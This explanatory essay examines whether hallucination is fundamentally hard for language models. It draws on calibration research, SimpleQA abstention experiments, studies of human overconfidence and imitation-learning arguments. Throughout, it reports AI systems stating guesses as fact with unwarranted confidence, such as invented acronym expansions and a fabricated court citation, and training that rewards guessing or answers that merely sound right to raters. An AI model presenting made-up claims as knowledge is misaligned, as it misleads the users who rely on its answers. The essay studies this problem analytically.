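# Is hallucination a fundamentally hard problem for language models trained on human-written text?

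## What does it mean to call hallucination fundamentally hard?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on models of this kind.

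Developers train such a model in two broad stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or a court filing but does not consistently answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate sample answers, then use reinforcement learning to make outputs more probable when human raters or automatic checks score them well.

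Assistants sometimes state falsehoods as though they were facts, which researchers call hallucination. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the assistants said that it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

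A hallucination in this sense is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In older work on machine summaries and translation, the word meant output that departed from the source document, and later authors extended it to faulty reasoning and even answers that openly admit doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

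Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. GPT-5's reply about PGGB is slightly awkward to classify, because it began by noting that the letters can mean different things depending on context. This note acknowledged that the abbreviation is ambiguous, but not that the expansion GPT-5 then gave might be made up.

### Calibration, and three things called confidence

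A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. If 45 of the answers at 90% and 30 of the answers at 60% are right, the model is calibrated, even though 25 of its answers are wrong. If only 30 of the answers at 90% are right, it is overconfident on those questions by 30 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues borrow their illustration of calibration from the statistician A. P. Dawid, who wrote in 1982 that it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

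Calibration requires little knowledge. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. Calibration also differs from freedom from hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all correct. They count the wrong answers at 0% as hallucinations, and add that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. Under Kim and colleagues' narrower definition, these answers would not count as hallucinations, because they are marked as low-confidence. That definition seems preferable when the question is about overconfidence, because otherwise every mistake counts as a hallucination,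 even when the model expresses low confidence in it.

What, though, is a model's confidence? Researchers measure at least three things under that name.

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Pretraining pushes them towards calibration, meaning that they match how often each word actually comes next. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose a certain word follows a context 60% of the time and one alternative follows otherwise. A model that gives the word 90% has an average penalty of about 0.98 (in natural logarithms), while one that gives it 60% has a penalty of about 0.67. Systematic gaps between probability and frequency raise the penalty, so training tends to close them. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this and cite supporting measurements on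 pretrained models. But these are frequencies of words in text, so a high token probability is a good guide to the truth only where writers usually get the matter right.

**Verbalised confidence** is the confidence expressed in a model's output, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a number ("90%"). It is generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities behind the answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, scores models both on their answers and on their after-the-fact estimates of their own accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues consulted the results in mid-2025, every reported model had accuracy below 30%, and most had calibration errors above 70%. Scores have changed since then, but these results show that stated confidence can be far from actual accuracy on hard questions.

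**The act of answering** is the third kind, and the easiest to overlook. When a user asks for a stranger's birthday and a model replies "September 10", it hasn't said how confident it is, but the reader takes this to mean that the model knows the date. The model could instead abstain by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context.

The birthday case shows how a model can be calibrated in one sense and overconfident in another. If the person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a well-calibrated base model should give each day a probability of about 1/365. But to generate text it has to pick one day, and it states that date the same way it would state Einstein's birthday. The date will be wrong 364 times in 365. If the user asks how sure the model is and it replies "90%", its verbalised confidence is also far too high, even though its token probabilities for the date are still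 correct. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, make the general point that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which users don't automatically see.

A model can also become more or less willing to answer without any change in its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question first on its own and then with a note saying that only fully correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

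| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini looks slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it is wrong more than three times as often. Adding one instruction raises GPT-5-mini's error rate to almost the same level. With the instruction, the share of questions it answers rises by roughly 62 percentage points, of which about 6 are right answers and 56 are wrong. So whether GPT-5-mini declined to answer a plain question was a useful sign of whether it could answer correctly.

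Measuring a model's overconfidence in choosing to answer requires a stated penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues propose questions with an open rubric, which includes the scoring for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the question. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −3. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%. For a general penalty *L*, the break-even point is *L*/(1 + *L*). They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the rule written into each question. At penalties of 3 and of 9, all four averaged below zero, so each would have scored better by abstaining on everything. This means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. The models were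 therefore overconfident in practice, which this method can show without asking them how sure they were.

### The argument from human text

One explanation for all this puts the blame on what models read. It runs in four steps:

1. Human writing claims more than its authors know.
2. A model that learns to imitate this writing inherits the trait.
3. Later training cannot fully remove it.
4. Therefore hallucination is a fundamentally hard problem for models that learn from human text.

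No single author seems to have published all four steps as one argument. The parts circulate separately, often with different reasons behind them.

*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the imitation step most clearly. It describes a model that writes a legal brief without knowing the precedents and invents some, since confident prose is the closest it can get to what a lawyer would write. The page adds that the model does this even when the user tells it to say "I don't know". This is close to the four-step argument but differs in two ways. First, the lawyer in the example knows the case law, so the human text contains no overclaiming. The model overclaims because it copies the manner of someone who has knowledge it lacks. Second, the behaviour persists despite an instruction in the prompt, but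 further training might still remove it.

Fortune (2023) quoted the worry that the errors left after tuning would be "harder for a person reading the text to notice, because they are more obscure". That is a reason to be concerned about the remaining errors, wherever they came from.

Others reject parts of the argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* attributes hallucination to a strategy of guessing. Training does not penalize wrong guesses, so guessing is always worthwhile, and companies then use post-training to reduce it to a level they find acceptable. The essay describes the model as initially "hallucinating 100% of the time", which must mean that it always guesses, because base models get well-known facts right. On this view, human overclaiming has no special role. Tim Hua, in a short online post, expects overconfidence to be fixable in principle, since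 pretraining should already have taught the model to be calibrated word by word and the remaining work is to draw out that calibration more generally. He is less sure that a model that learned to forecast world events well would also judge its own work well. Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods in the training data can cause hallucinations, but they argue that a base model would be prone to them even if its training text were free of errors and included plenty of abstentions.

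The argument also has a gap. Its first three steps concern overconfidence, which is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy over many statements, but its conclusion concerns hallucinations, which are individual false statements. Either can occur without the other. The base model with the perfectly calibrated calendar still produces a false birthday nearly every time, and an overconfident model produces no falsehoods on questions it always gets right. The conclusion follows only if overconfidence is what keeps the model answering when it should abstain, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

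### Four readings of "fundamentally hard"

The conclusion is ambiguous too. People who call hallucination fundamental, or inevitable, may mean any of four things.

Calling hallucination fundamentally hard can mean that no model can avoid it entirely. Müller and colleagues report a theorem by Xu and others (2024) that no computable language model can match the truth on every possible input. A Scientific American article that discusses a proof of this kind is headlined *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*.

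Calling hallucination fundamentally hard can mean that it is unavoidable under a given training objective. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, says hallucinations will persist as long as next-token prediction remains the core mechanism.

*Removable only at a price.* Kalai and colleagues observe that reducing hallucination often lowers accuracy, and that this discourages developers from adopting the remedies.

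Calling hallucination fundamentally hard can mean that it is unsolved so far. In May 2026, Axios reported that AI tools may be hallucinating less but still give wrong answers in "hyper-confident language" (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*).

These claims call for different evidence. A theorem can settle whether any model could be free of error, given a precise definition of error. Whether an objective makes hallucination unavoidable depends on how far post-training can move a model away from that objective. *New sources of inaccuracy* makes a stronger claim about this than Kalai and colleagues do. They derive the pressure towards error for pretrained models, and say that aligned models should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in the pretraining sense. Recent test results are enough to support the claim that the problem is unsolved, but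 the next model release could make that claim outdated.

The number of right answers lost by abstaining can be measured. Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy on the same four frontier models: the model generates two independent answers, judges whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. Grok 4's right answers on SimpleQA fell from 49% to 36%, while its wrong answers fell from about 47% to about 15%, judging from their penalised scores. Claude Opus 4.5's right answers fell less, from 37% to 34%, and its wrong answers fell from about 30% to about 20%. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would harm the user, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would give both models a lower score.

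Confusion between the readings has already produced a misleading headline. After OpenAI published its work on the subject in September 2025, Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) relayed a Computerworld report that the company had admitted its models would always hallucinate because of mathematical constraints that no engineering could overcome. OpenAI's own announcement, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), does call hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models". But it also lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, because a model can abstain when uncertain. It does treat 100% accuracy as unattainable, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The two positions are compatible because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, though it would also be useless.

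Even if all its premises are true, the argument from human text cannot show that hallucination is unavoidable for every model. It depends on what people happen to have written, so it would not apply to a model that learned from different text. At most, it supports the claim that hallucination cannot be fully removed from models that begin by imitating human writing. That claim would hold whether the remaining errors affected one answer in a million or one in five, a difference that would matter greatly to anyone relying on the answers.

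### Amodei's comparison with people

Some in the industry doubt that hallucination is a barrier at all. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told reporters in San Francisco that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though in more surprising ways. Maxwell Zeff (2025) reported the remark for TechCrunch in *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans*. Amodei was answering a question, and he said that this was what he suspected and that it depended on how one measured. He added that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time. Zeff mentions no data behind the comparison, and notes that it is difficult to verify because most hallucination tests compare models with one another. Amodei also conceded that it might be a problem that models present untrue things so confidently.

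Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports that internal tests had shown Claude 3.5 outperforming people on structured factual quizzes, and that Amodei had cited such studies at VivaTech 2025, a trade fair in Paris. But the article appeared on 26 May, and Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, places the fair in June. The Business Today article also identifies no study that a reader could look up, so it is safer to describe Amodei's claim as an informed impression.

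It would be hard to test whether models make fewer mistakes than people, because the result depends on the questions. A current model would very likely beat most people on a quiz about the terms of office of nineteenth-century vice presidents. But most people would do better than all three assistants if asked what PGGB stands for, because they would say they had no idea. Even if models did make fewer mistakes, that would not count against the argument from human text. People may well overclaim in what they write, and a model could inherit some of that habit and still make fewer mistakes than they do.

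## Is human writing overconfident?

The first step of the argument from human text combines two claims, that people are overconfident and that their writing is overconfident. Neither implies the other. Someone who overrates her memory may still look up every date before she publishes. A lawyer who privately gives his client a 30% chance of winning will leave that number out of his brief. The evidence on people is also far better than the evidence on text.

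### How sure people are, and how often they are right

In experiments published in 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff showed people 12 drawings by children, some European and some Asian. Participants guessed the continent for each drawing and said how likely their guess was to be right. Random guessing would get about half right. According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, 53% of the answers were right, while average confidence was 68%. In another experiment, participants read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted which would rise and which would fall. They were right 47% of the time, and their average confidence was 65%.

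The experimenters picked these two tasks because they were extremely difficult. General-knowledge questions produce a smaller gap. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right about 60% of the time when they claim 70% confidence, and about 75% of the time when they claim 90%. When they claim to be completely certain, they are wrong about 20% of the time.

Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people just use percentages loosely by asking for odds instead. Participants picked the more common of two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or longer, they were still right only 85 to 90% of the time. The researchers also offered bets on answers that participants had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 39 of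 42 people were willing to gamble. In a follow-up with actual bets, 13 of 19 people agreed to play. They were wrong on 12% of those answers, while odds of 50 to 1 imply about 2%.

Researchers have found similar results when they ask people for a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, such as the length of a river. Plous reports that the right answer fell outside the range in 32% of nearly 15,000 such judgments.

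How overconfident people are depends on how hard the questions are, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) compared 16 experiments and sub-experiments with two-choice questions. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence only ranged from 65% to 86%. People were less confident on harder questions, but not by enough. On easy questions, where accuracy is above about 80%, people are often underconfident.

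Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and got 76% right on both. They were no better calibrated on psychology, which suggests that expertise didn't give them a special sense of where their knowledge ends.

But there are exceptions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The students had no training in probability and no expertise in foreign affairs, but their estimates were nearly perfectly calibrated over most of the probability scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain this.

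### What the experiments measure

"Overconfidence" has at least three meanings in this research, which Moore and Healy (2008) separate in *The trouble with overconfidence*:

- Overestimation means thinking that you did better than you did.
- Overplacement means thinking that you did better than other people when you did not.
- Overprecision means being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. If people are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, and 20% of them scored above 5, they are overprecise.

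Overestimation and overplacement move in opposite directions as tasks get harder. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. A general tendency to think too well of oneself would not produce this pattern.

Moore and Healy attribute these errors in self-assessment to imperfect information, according to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025). An invented example shows how the errors can arise without vanity. Suppose people usually get 5 out of 10 on quizzes, and then everyone gets 2 on a hard one. They can tell it went badly but not exactly how badly, so they guess between 2 and 5, say 3. They know even less about how others did, so their guess for others stays closer to the usual score, say 4. They have overestimated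 their own score but placed themselves below average. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 8, the same reasoning leads them to guess 7 for themselves and 6 for others, so they underestimate their own score but place themselves above average.

The hard-easy effect may have a similar origin. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) consider regression to the mean, a statistical artefact, the simplest explanation. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through people's noisy sense of how they are doing, so harder questions lower accuracy more than confidence. Rival accounts include the theory in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991), which also covers both overconfidence and the hard-easy effect.

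In one way, this objection matters very little for the argument from human text. If people are wrong about a fifth of the things they say they are certain of, anyone who believes those claims will be misled about a fifth of the time, whatever the cause. The ranges that miss 32% of the time are also hard to attribute to the difficulty of a few chosen quizzes, since they come from many experiments.

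If overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are, it also depends on who picks them, so the laboratory results may not carry over to writing. Experimenters pick the questions in the laboratory, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a short list can easily include too many "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, on which most people are confidently wrong. Authors mostly pick their own subjects, and they can look things up. Someone who writes a guide to repairing bicycles has probably repaired some. If authors are right more than 80% of the time on the subjects they choose, the same experiments suggest they would show little overconfidence, or even some underconfidence.

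### People who are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. Of those he graded "almost certain to be verified", 98.5% came true, compared with 78.7% of those he graded "doubtful". He was right more often when he was more confident, but most readers would take "doubtful" to mean much less likely than 79%. Words of doubt are a poor guide to how likely a writer is to be right, and here they made the forecasts sound less reliable than they were.

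People convey uncertainty more accurately with numbers. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. For the period immediately after each forecast, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 3 percentage points on average. Allan Murphy, who studied these forecasters, attributed this accuracy to their years of experience with probabilities and to the data coming from their real work.

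Earlier forecasters had done less well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain at most probability levels. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that they may have been cautious because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. If so, the forecasters published higher probabilities than they believed because of how the public would react.

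Plous adds expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers to the list of people with little or no overconfidence, and notes that all of these groups get regular feedback on their judgments. But physicians diagnosing pneumonia were substantially overconfident in the study he cites. Physicians have plenty of experience too, so experience alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence.

Training experiments support the idea that feedback matters. In 1958, Adams and Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and state their confidence in each answer. After each of five sessions, participants saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. By the last session, 13 of the 14 had improved, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy had fallen by 48%. The gap grew by 36% in a control group of six people who did not get this feedback.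 A later experiment by the same researchers suggested that the skill transfers to new tasks. Eight people practised on coloured dots, general statements and lifted weights over four days. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on word pairs than eight people who had received no feedback. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough estimates.

In a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, calibration training made psychology students slightly less confident but no more accurate. The students used personality test results to distinguish psychiatric patients from medical patients. After the training, their average confidence fell from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

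In all of these cases, people stated a probability and then found out how often they had been right, but most authors do neither. For example, someone who writes that a battle took place in 1643 gives no probability and may never learn that it took place in 1644.

### Who writes, and what the genre leaves out

Even if every author were perfectly calibrated, their collected writing would give a misleading picture of what people know, because people who don't know about a subject mostly don't write about it.

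Suppose 5 of the 100 people in a village know when its church was built. Each of the 5 writes down the year in a parish newsletter or on a local history website. The other 95 have no reason to publish that they don't know. The written record then contains 5 correct statements and no admissions of ignorance. A researcher who asked every villager would collect 5 answers and, if people were honest, 95 replies of "I don't know".

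The five authors were all right to be sure of what they wrote, so none of them overclaimed. Their statements are perfectly calibrated, but they contain almost no examples of how people write when they don't know something.

Now suppose that 2 of the other 95 misremember the year and publish the wrong one just as confidently. Five of the seven published statements are right, or about 71%. If all seven read as certain, the text is overconfident by 29 percentage points. That figure depends on how many mistaken people publish, and it would be the same whether 93 villagers stayed silent or 9,300 did. So silence hides ignorance, but it doesn't by itself make the text overconfident.

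It is unclear how many published statements are wrong. If authors published only what they were certain of and were as unreliable as the laboratory participants, about a fifth of their statements would be wrong. The true share is probably lower for subjects that authors chose and could check, and higher for rumours.

People do write down some of what they don't know, but mostly as questions. Someone who can't get a program to run describes the problem on a forum, and readers who don't know the answer don't reply. "I don't know" is more common in transcripts of interviews and court hearings, where somebody has to respond.

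Text in some genres, such as encyclopedias and textbooks, also sounds confident partly because its writers leave out material they are unsure about. If encyclopedia editors can't find out when a composer was born, they may print "date unknown", but they don't list everything else they couldn't find out about the composer. A textbook writer can leave out a topic she doesn't understand. These omissions make the text more reliable, but readers don't see the decision to leave something out.

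Legal briefs are different because lawyers are expected to sound confident. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a case each write that the law clearly favours their client. At most one of them can be right, so a collection of such briefs, taken literally, is badly overconfident. But each lawyer may privately have a sensible view of the odds, and judges know how to discount what they read. Advertisements and campaign speeches are similar.

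### Counting hedges

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in text that language models learn from. The text came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and is part of the Pile, a widely used pretraining dataset.

| Expressions per million words | In questions | In answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
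| Uncertainty, such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People answering questions used uncertain expressions about four times as often as certain ones, while people asking for help used certain expressions slightly more often than uncertain ones. This is surprising if one expects those who answer to overclaim.

However, these phrases often don't mean what they appear to mean. Zhou and colleagues read samples to see how people used them. In questions, "I'm sure" was often part of a modest remark like "I'm sure it's a simple error", made by someone who had no idea what the error was. In answers, "I think" was often politeness, as in "I think you meant to write...", where the writer may have had no doubt. In that case, the text expresses less confidence than the writer had, contrary to the premise.

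Counting the phrase "100%" as a sign of confidence would give the wrong result. Zhou and colleagues looked at 100 examples of the phrase, half from questions and half from answers, and found only 3 that expressed complete certainty. Another 44 contained a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not 100% sure".

These counts have two larger limits. One is that most statements carry no marker. If a sentence has about 20 words, a million words is 50,000 sentences, and the 540 expressions counted in answers would appear in roughly 1% of them. The true share of marked sentences must be higher, because the list leaves out many common hedges, such as "probably" and "as far as I know". But most answers on Stack Exchange probably still consist largely of bare statements, such as "use this function" or "change that setting". Readers take those as confident, as they do when a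 model gives a date without comment.

The other limit is that Zhou and colleagues counted phrases without checking whether the answers were right. Forum members who hedged constantly would still be overconfident if they were wrong often enough.

Human writing also contains examples of doubt. Scientific papers contain a great deal of hedging. Zhou and colleagues, for example, write that their findings "may suggest" that models mimic the language they have observed, and they include a limitations section noting that they studied only English. Journals print corrections, and forum users edit answers that turned out to be wrong.

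But people can hedge in the proper form and still hedge by the wrong amount. The people who gave 98% ranges hedged by giving a range instead of a single number, and their ranges were still far too narrow.

### Which version of the premise stands

People tend to be overconfident when they answer hard questions chosen by someone else and get no feedback. This doesn't hold for easy questions, for weather forecasters, or for some groups that turned out to be well calibrated. Authors choose their subjects and can check their facts, so these laboratory results don't settle how reliable their published statements are.

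No one has proven that human text as a whole is overconfident. The claim is plausible for advocacy and advertising, but much less so for a good reference work. To test it, someone would have to take a large random sample of statements from a pretraining corpus, judge how confident each one sounds, and check how many are true. The phrase counts from Stack Exchange fall far short of such a test.

There is much better support for a more modest claim, that people write down what they know far more often than they write down that they don't know. This support comes mainly from reasoning about who writes and why, as in the village church example, and measurements would help. But it is hard to see how the claim could be false for encyclopedias, textbooks or most websites. It can also be true even if no author overstated what they knew.

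This changes the first step of the argument, which originally said that human writing claims more than its authors know. The evidence better supports the claim that human writing mostly records claims that people had some reason to make, but often leaves out the reason. A date of birth in a biographical dictionary looks the same whether the author found it in a baptismal register or copied it from an unreliable memoir.

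## How could imitating text teach a model to claim more than it knows?

The compiler of a biographical dictionary may have checked a date in a baptismal register, but only the date reaches a language model's training data. During pretraining, the model's penalty, or loss, depends only on the probability it assigned to the words on the page, so it learns to produce the kind of sentence people write after checking a fact, without having checked anything.

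This gap between what the author knew and what the model knows can make an imitator overclaim even if every author was careful and right. Leo Gao described this problem early, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). ("Behavior cloning" means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour.) An expert asks a question only when she needs to. A system that imitates her asks just as rarely, although it knows less, so it guesses the missing information and acts as confidently as she did with the real information. Gao adds that nothing in the output marks the guess. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that imitation is still "the dominant paradigm" for understanding how language models learn.

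Imitating people can also make a model underconfident when it knows more than they do. Gao expects such a model to gather information it doesn't need and then make decisions as poor as theirs. For example, a model with excellent recall might hedge about a software bug because people on forums do.

### The lawyer's brief

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It compares two passages from legal briefs. One cites real decisions, including Thomas v. Roach, 165 F.3d 137 (2d Cir. 1999). The other shows what a model might write if it didn't know the case law, and cites "Carson v. Haddonfield, 115 F.3d 64 (8th Cir. 2005)".

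The invented citation has the same parts as a real one, in the same order: two names with "v." between them, a volume, a page, a court and a year. It matches the real text wherever the wording is standard and differs only in the names and numbers, which a model that doesn't know the case has to guess. "I don't know the precedent" matches almost none of the real text, so text prediction reinforces the invented citation more strongly than the admission.

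The match is superficial, though. The Federal Reporter ("F.3d") numbers its volumes in order of publication. If volume 165 contains a case from 1999, volume 115 can't contain one from 2005, so a lawyer could spot the error without looking up the case.

The page also explains why telling the model to admit ignorance may not help. The model may then imitate a lawyer who would admit to not knowing a precedent, but who does know the precedents and so never needs to say "I don't know".

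A footnote on the page claims only that training on text prediction reinforces paragraphs with invented citations more than paragraphs that say "I don't know". It does not claim that models hallucinate because they are motivated to sound like lawyers. The footnote calls the resulting machinery inside the model "anyone's guess". It could be a single drive to imitate, sixteen motivations that add up to something similar, or nothing that deserves the name of motivation. The main text is less careful when it contrasts what users want with what AIs "actually try to do". Comparing the two passages supports the footnote's version.

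### What it costs to say "I don't know"

For example, suppose that when a text answers a question about someone's birthday, the writer gives a date 99% of the time and says they don't know 1% of the time. If a model has no information about the person, what probabilities should it give to these two kinds of answer to get the lowest loss?

The loss in next-word prediction is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The model should therefore give "I don't know" a probability of 1% and divide the other 99% equally among the 365 dates, or about 0.27% each. If it then picks an answer at random according to these probabilities, it states a date 99% of the time, and 364 out of 365 of those dates are wrong. It therefore states a false date about 98.7% of the time, even though its probabilities are calibrated.

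Other policies can be compared by their average loss, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A loss of 0 means the model gave the actual text a probability of 1. A loss of 1 nat means a probability of about 37%, and each further nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Model | Chance of "I don't know" | Chance of a false date | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the birthday | 1% | 0% | 0.06 nats |
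| Knows nothing | 1% | 98.7% | 5.90 nats |
| Knows nothing | 50% | 49.9% | 6.53 nats |
| Knows nothing | 99% | 1.0% | 10.40 nats |

Raising abstention from 1% to 50% halves the number of false dates, but it increases the loss from about 5.90 to 6.53 nats. On average, the model then gives the actual text a little over half the probability it gave before. Training therefore discourages the model from abstaining more often, though the model could lower its loss a great deal by learning the birthday.

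The 1% reflects how often the people who wrote the texts said "I don't know". If half of all texts said it, the best imitator would say it half the time, even about people whose birthdays it had learned. How often it abstained would depend on what the writers knew, regardless of what the model itself knew.

Real text contains more clues than this. Encyclopedias print "date unknown" more often for medieval composers than for living politicians, and a model can learn that pattern. But the pattern reflects what historians could not find out, so it gives the model no reason to abstain on a town councillor whose birthday is on record but was not in its training data. Running prose also often has no natural place to abstain, since almost every human writer follows "Her birthday is" with a date.

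Kalai and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to derive a lower bound on a base model's errors. The bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the model's training data.

### How a guess becomes evidence

The birthday calculation explains why a model states a date, but not why it might then say it is 90% sure. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a mechanism that could produce this second error.

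They imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew beforehand. In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that learns these records perfectly will also predict the expert's behaviour perfectly.

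Now the model has to choose for itself. Since the expert opened each box half the time, the model picks one at random, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, when the right probability is 1/2. It does this because in the records the expert chose box 1 only when the prize was there. The model has treated its own guess as if it were the expert's informed choice, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

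The model uses P(prize | box 1) = 1, the probability of a prize given that the expert opened box 1. It should use P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2, where "do" means that the model chose the box itself, without the expert's knowledge. This correction requires a causal model in which the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can't work out the right answer from the choices and results alone if it has no information about the hidden cause behind them.

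The error disappears if the model has the information the expert had, or if its observations are enough to infer it. So a model should be less prone to this error when it summarises a document in its prompt than when it recalls a fact from memory.

People who publish a birthday usually have a source for it. Suppose that 95% of published birthdays are right. If a model guessed "September 10" and then treated the date as if a human author had written it, it would give the date a 95% chance of being right, when the true chance is 1 in 365. It might go on to mention the person's star sign. If the user asked whether it was sure, it might answer as people who publish dates usually do. Because 95% is the right level of trust in the human authors' dates, the model's stated confidence could be far too high even if none of those authors had overclaimed.

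This argument is about an idealised imitator. A real assistant may do better, since its conversations mark which words came from the user and which from the model, and training could teach it to discount its own statements.

### Sample answers that go beyond the model's knowledge

A gap between what the writer knows and what the model knows also appears, on a smaller scale, when developers train a model to imitate sample answers from a hired writer or another model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, part of the public series described in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

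In his examples, reported by The Decoder, a base model has already learned that Star Wars is science fiction, so training it on a sample answer containing that fact teaches it to answer from what it knows. But if the model has never come across the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", encourages it to make things up. The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows.

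Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument that training a model on an answer it couldn't have given itself teaches it to make up answers, if it generalises from the example as developers want. Merely memorising the answer would do little harm. Goldberg pointed out that training a model to copy a stronger model's answers creates the same problem, and may also teach the weaker model to decline questions it could have answered. Both he and Schulman saw reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model when to abstain, though Schulman warned that human raters approve of answers that sound right.

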